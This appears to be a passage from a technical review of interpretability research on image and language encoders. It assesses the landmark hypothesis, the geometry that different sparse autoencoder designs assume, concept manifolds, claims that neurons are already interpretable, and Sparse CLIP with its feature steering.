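Unlike in an SAE, the weights in a group have to add up to one. Suppose "brown" is the landmark (1, 0) and "white" is (0, 1). A patch that is 70% brown and 30% white contributes (0.7, 0.3). No patch can contribute more brown than (1, 0), whereas an SAE feature for brown has no such limit. The idea resembles the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a region around a typical example.

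The main theoretical argument comes from attention. For each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The layer applies a linear map to each head's result and adds them up, so its output is always a sum of weighted averages. DINOv2's training also compares images and hidden patches with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes, which could encourage the model to organise tokens around landmarks.

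Two gaps weaken the argument from attention. First, the vectors a head averages are computed from the image being processed, so they change with every image, whereas landmarks such as "rabbit" and "brown" are supposed to be the same for all images. Second, the proof doesn't cover the output of the MLPs between attention layers, which is also part of the residual stream.

### Does the evidence favour landmarks?

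Fel and colleagues present three observations, which they call preliminary. The first is that points on a straight line between two tokens quickly become unlike any real token, while a path that hops between neighbouring tokens stays close to the data. They count this as support for their hypothesis, but the possible sums of weighted averages over fixed groups form a convex shape, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The result could still be consistent with their hypothesis if tokens fill only part of that shape or if different tokens use different groups, but it would then also fit many other hypotheses. The hopping path has to stay near real tokens because it consists of them.

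The second test reconstructs the tokens of each image as weighted averages of a few landmarks. With only ten landmarks per image, the error is lower than the SAE's. The comparison favours the landmarks because they are fitted separately to each image, while the SAE has one dictionary for all of ImageNet and eight active features per token. Ten landmarks span at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis with nine directions would always fit an image at least as well. The result confirms that each image's tokens vary in few dimensions, but it doesn't show that landmarks are the reason.

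Finally, landmarks fall into groups that are active together, as the hypothesis predicts. These groups appear after clustering, which tends to arrange even noisy data into blocks, so a comparison with shuffled data would be useful.

If the hypothesis is right, steering should have a natural stopping point. One would move a token towards the "brown" landmark and stop there, rather than push it ever further along the "brown" direction. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why stronger steering often stops helping and then does harm. But a strong edit can also do harm simply by overwhelming the other information in the token, so a direct comparison of the two kinds of steering would be better evidence.

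If the hypothesis is true, concepts are also harder to find, because one can divide the same shape into groups of landmarks in many ways. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also the sum of two triangles. The activations of one layer can't show which division the encoder uses, so Fel and colleagues recommend also using attention weights and earlier layers.

### Each type of SAE assumes a geometry

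An SAE produces directions regardless of the activations' shape. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) describes a duality between SAEs and the geometry of concepts, meaning that each SAE design captures concepts with some shapes and misses others.

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires when the activation is on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK feature fires when its output is among the largest. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling the activation doubles every output, so which TopK features fire depends on the activation's angle but not its length. For example, if one concept is at (1, 0) and another at (3, 0), a ReLU feature with a threshold of 2 can pick out the second, but a TopK SAE without offsets selects the same features for both. Neither type has a single feature that fires only in a small region around a landmark. SpaDE, designed by Hindupur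 and colleagues, instead represents activations as weighted averages of dictionary entries, much like the landmark hypothesis.

A successful SAE is therefore weak evidence that the encoder stores concepts as directions. The same caution applies to archetypal analysis and landmarks.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts, like temperature or hue, vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies such concepts in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a bowl-shaped surface. The researchers call these shapes manifolds. The model seems to use them, because moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed its output gradually.

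An SAE can represent such a shape in different ways. Suppose temperature follows a curve in a plane:

- **Capture:** Two features are active at every temperature, and their relative strengths give the value.
- **Tiling:** Separate features fire for "freezing", "mild" and "hot", each on its own stretch of the curve.
- **Dilution:** Many redundant features fire at each point, some on narrow stretches and others on wide ones.

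Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs tend towards dilution. They also trained SAEs with 512 features on artificial 128-dimensional data containing known shapes. The SAEs captured these shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with many more, features lost their specific meanings.

They prove that capture is possible if, among other conditions, no two atoms are too similar. For a shape that needs $k$ dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms has to be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for two dimensions and 1/7 for four. Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary doesn't meet this condition, because it contains pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions and so have an absolute similarity near 1.

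SAEs can still be useful when concepts are curved. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry in its code, so the important question is whether people can find it there. They look for groups of features whose firing is linked, including features that rarely fire together, as "freezing" and "hot" would. Looking only for features with similar directions can miss such groups. On the artificial data, their method recovered the original shapes without labels.

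This would also help explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since one run might divide the temperature curve into three stretches and another into five. Changing a single feature would then tend to push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

These results come from a language model and artificial data. The orientation-tuned features in vision transformers look like tiling, because each responds to a limited range of angles on a circle. Researchers could test this by checking whether Bhalla and colleagues' method groups those features together.

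### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs may also be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata helped write the 2020 article that made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts well known. That neuron is in InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network in which hardly any last-layer neurons seemed interpretable.

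Cammarata now blames InceptionV1's architecture and the poor tools of the time. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are "easily interpretable". Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

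Much of the evidence comes from reinterpreting old examples. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news account of the essay, reports that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. In another well-known example, InceptionV1 seemed to store information about cars in dog neurons. Cammarata's team traced and removed connections and concluded that those neurons detect symmetrical things facing the camera.

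Cammarata uses the term recursive generalisation for the way a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to green broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell whether the image shows flowers or broccoli. The neuron is therefore not monosemantic, even though its history explains why it responds to both.

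The most direct test of superposition was to shrink an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrain the network. If the network packed unrelated features together when it had too few neurons, each of the 10 should have responded to several unrelated features. Instead they were interpretable but broader, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is a fairly weak test, though, because superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, and curves appear in almost every photograph. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, networks also kept only the most important features when all of them were always active. Shrinking a late layer, which has to represent many rare objects, would be more informative.

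### How Cammarata judged the neurons

高 says the vision results are based on improved visualisations. These are images that an algorithm generates to activate a neuron, here adjusted to activate it the way real photographs do. The team also looked at what suppresses each neuron. 高 attributes the 99% figure to modern designs such as ConvNeXt, while Cammarata's summary gives it for the improved InceptionV1.

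Images generated for a neuron show what activates it most strongly, so they can miss a second, weaker role. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in language models have one main job, but says the share depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single thing. Cammarata also warns against relying heavily on any single score. The figure for vision models would be more convincing if raters had also judged images generated for random directions, without knowing which images came from neurons.

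高 reports that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that these features may be artefacts of the SAE. Pach and colleagues found the opposite using the monosemanticity score, but that score gives nearly every dense neuron the dataset average, so it can't settle the dispute. A better test would show people neurons and SAE features that fire equally often.

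### Replies from other researchers

In early reactions covered by the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the post gave the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

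The technical follow-ups are about language models:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper, conclude that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can explain them.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
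- A sceptical reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

The last result shows that an explanation can be hard to read even when each neuron is readable, because a person may have to read thousands of neurons for one token. SAEs with hundreds of active features have a milder version of the same problem.

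For image encoders, the most useful distinction is between the hidden units of each layer's MLP and the residual stream or final embedding. Most of the dictionaries in this report decompose the residual stream or the final embedding, which have no special axes. Cammarata's language-model results concern MLP hidden units, where the non-linear step acts on each unit separately, which is a reason to expect each unit to have its own meaning. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP hidden units, partly because the residual stream needs more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

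If Linsefors is right, SAEs can be useful even when a model's neurons are readable. Researchers could directly study the 3,072 hidden units in each layer of a Base-size vision transformer, but they would still need a way to decompose CLIP's 768-number embedding. Testing the hidden units in CLIP and DINOv2 would show whether Cammarata's findings extend beyond a convolutional network trained on labels.

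### Training CLIP to be sparse

*Sparse CLIP*, which researchers at Meta and Oxford published in January 2026, makes the embedding itself sparse by changing only the end of each encoder. The final linear map produces 55,296 numbers instead of 768, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Training uses CLIP's normal loss, with no decoder, reconstruction error or sparsity penalty.

The embedding becomes sparse because the loss pushes each image away from thousands of wrong captions. Two non-negative vectors have a cosine similarity of zero only if they share no active features, so the encoder has to avoid sharing features between an image and its wrong captions. This favours specific features that are rarely active.

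In small experiments with 15 million image–text pairs, the wider output improved accuracy only with the ReLU, and the ReLU alone lowered it. Adding an L1 penalty or a TopK rule gave worse results, probably because these made the code very sparse before the encoder had learned much. The researchers could control sparsity by limiting the factor by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. They can't fully explain this, but a smaller factor means the right caption needs a larger lead in similarity, which may push the similarities of the wrong captions closer to zero.

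Two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 were trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, along with an ordinary CLIP for comparison. Retrieval accuracy is how often the correct match is ranked first.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Hard photos | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| Average of six general sets, including those two | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
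| Average of six fine-grained sets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The sparse versions classify images about as well as ordinary CLIP. However, the gain on the general sets comes from the hard photos, and without them the first sparse version is slightly behind ordinary CLIP on average. Both versions are clearly worse at retrieval. The researchers think this is because the sparse encoders concentrate on an image's main subject, while the captions in the retrieval test often describe several things. The wider output gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, which may account for some of the gains.

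Using reconstructions from one of Prisma's SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 in place of the original activations lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. That 1.3-point loss isn't much larger than Sparse CLIP's 0.9-point loss, and the encoders differ in size.

### Shared features and steering

Most of Sparse CLIP's features fire on both images and text, unlike those of SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings. Researchers can therefore name a feature by running a list of words through the text encoder and seeing which activate it most. A "British" feature responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, and to the names of British cities. Features already fired on both images and text after 1% of training, but their meanings could still change a lot, as with one that responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham.

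The researchers measured interpretability by averaging the similarity between the images that activate each feature. On ImageNet, the sparser version of Sparse CLIP scored 0.559, compared with 0.519 for the Prisma SAE and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. But Sparse CLIP had 344 active features per image and the Prisma SAE had 916, and sparser codes usually score better on such measures. An SAE with 20 active features would be a stronger baseline. Sparse CLIP's description of an image is also hard for a person to read with 344 features active.

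For the steering test, the researchers connected the sparser encoder to Llama 3.1 8B and asked it to name the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They used the text encoder to find the features for the correct label and set them to zero, then raised the features for a randomly chosen label. The answers shifted from the correct label towards the new one. Changing one or two features at moderate strength worked well, but strong edits to many features often produced abnormally long, garbled answers.

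This kind of steering has no reconstruction error because the features are the encoder's actual output. A user can find the right features by typing a word. The researchers didn't compare it with an SAE or a difference-of-means direction on the same images, so it isn't clear how much better it works. The layers before the output are as dense as in ordinary CLIP. The features also belong to a newly trained network, so someone who wants to understand the CLIP or DINOv2 model they already use still has to decompose its activations or study its neurons.
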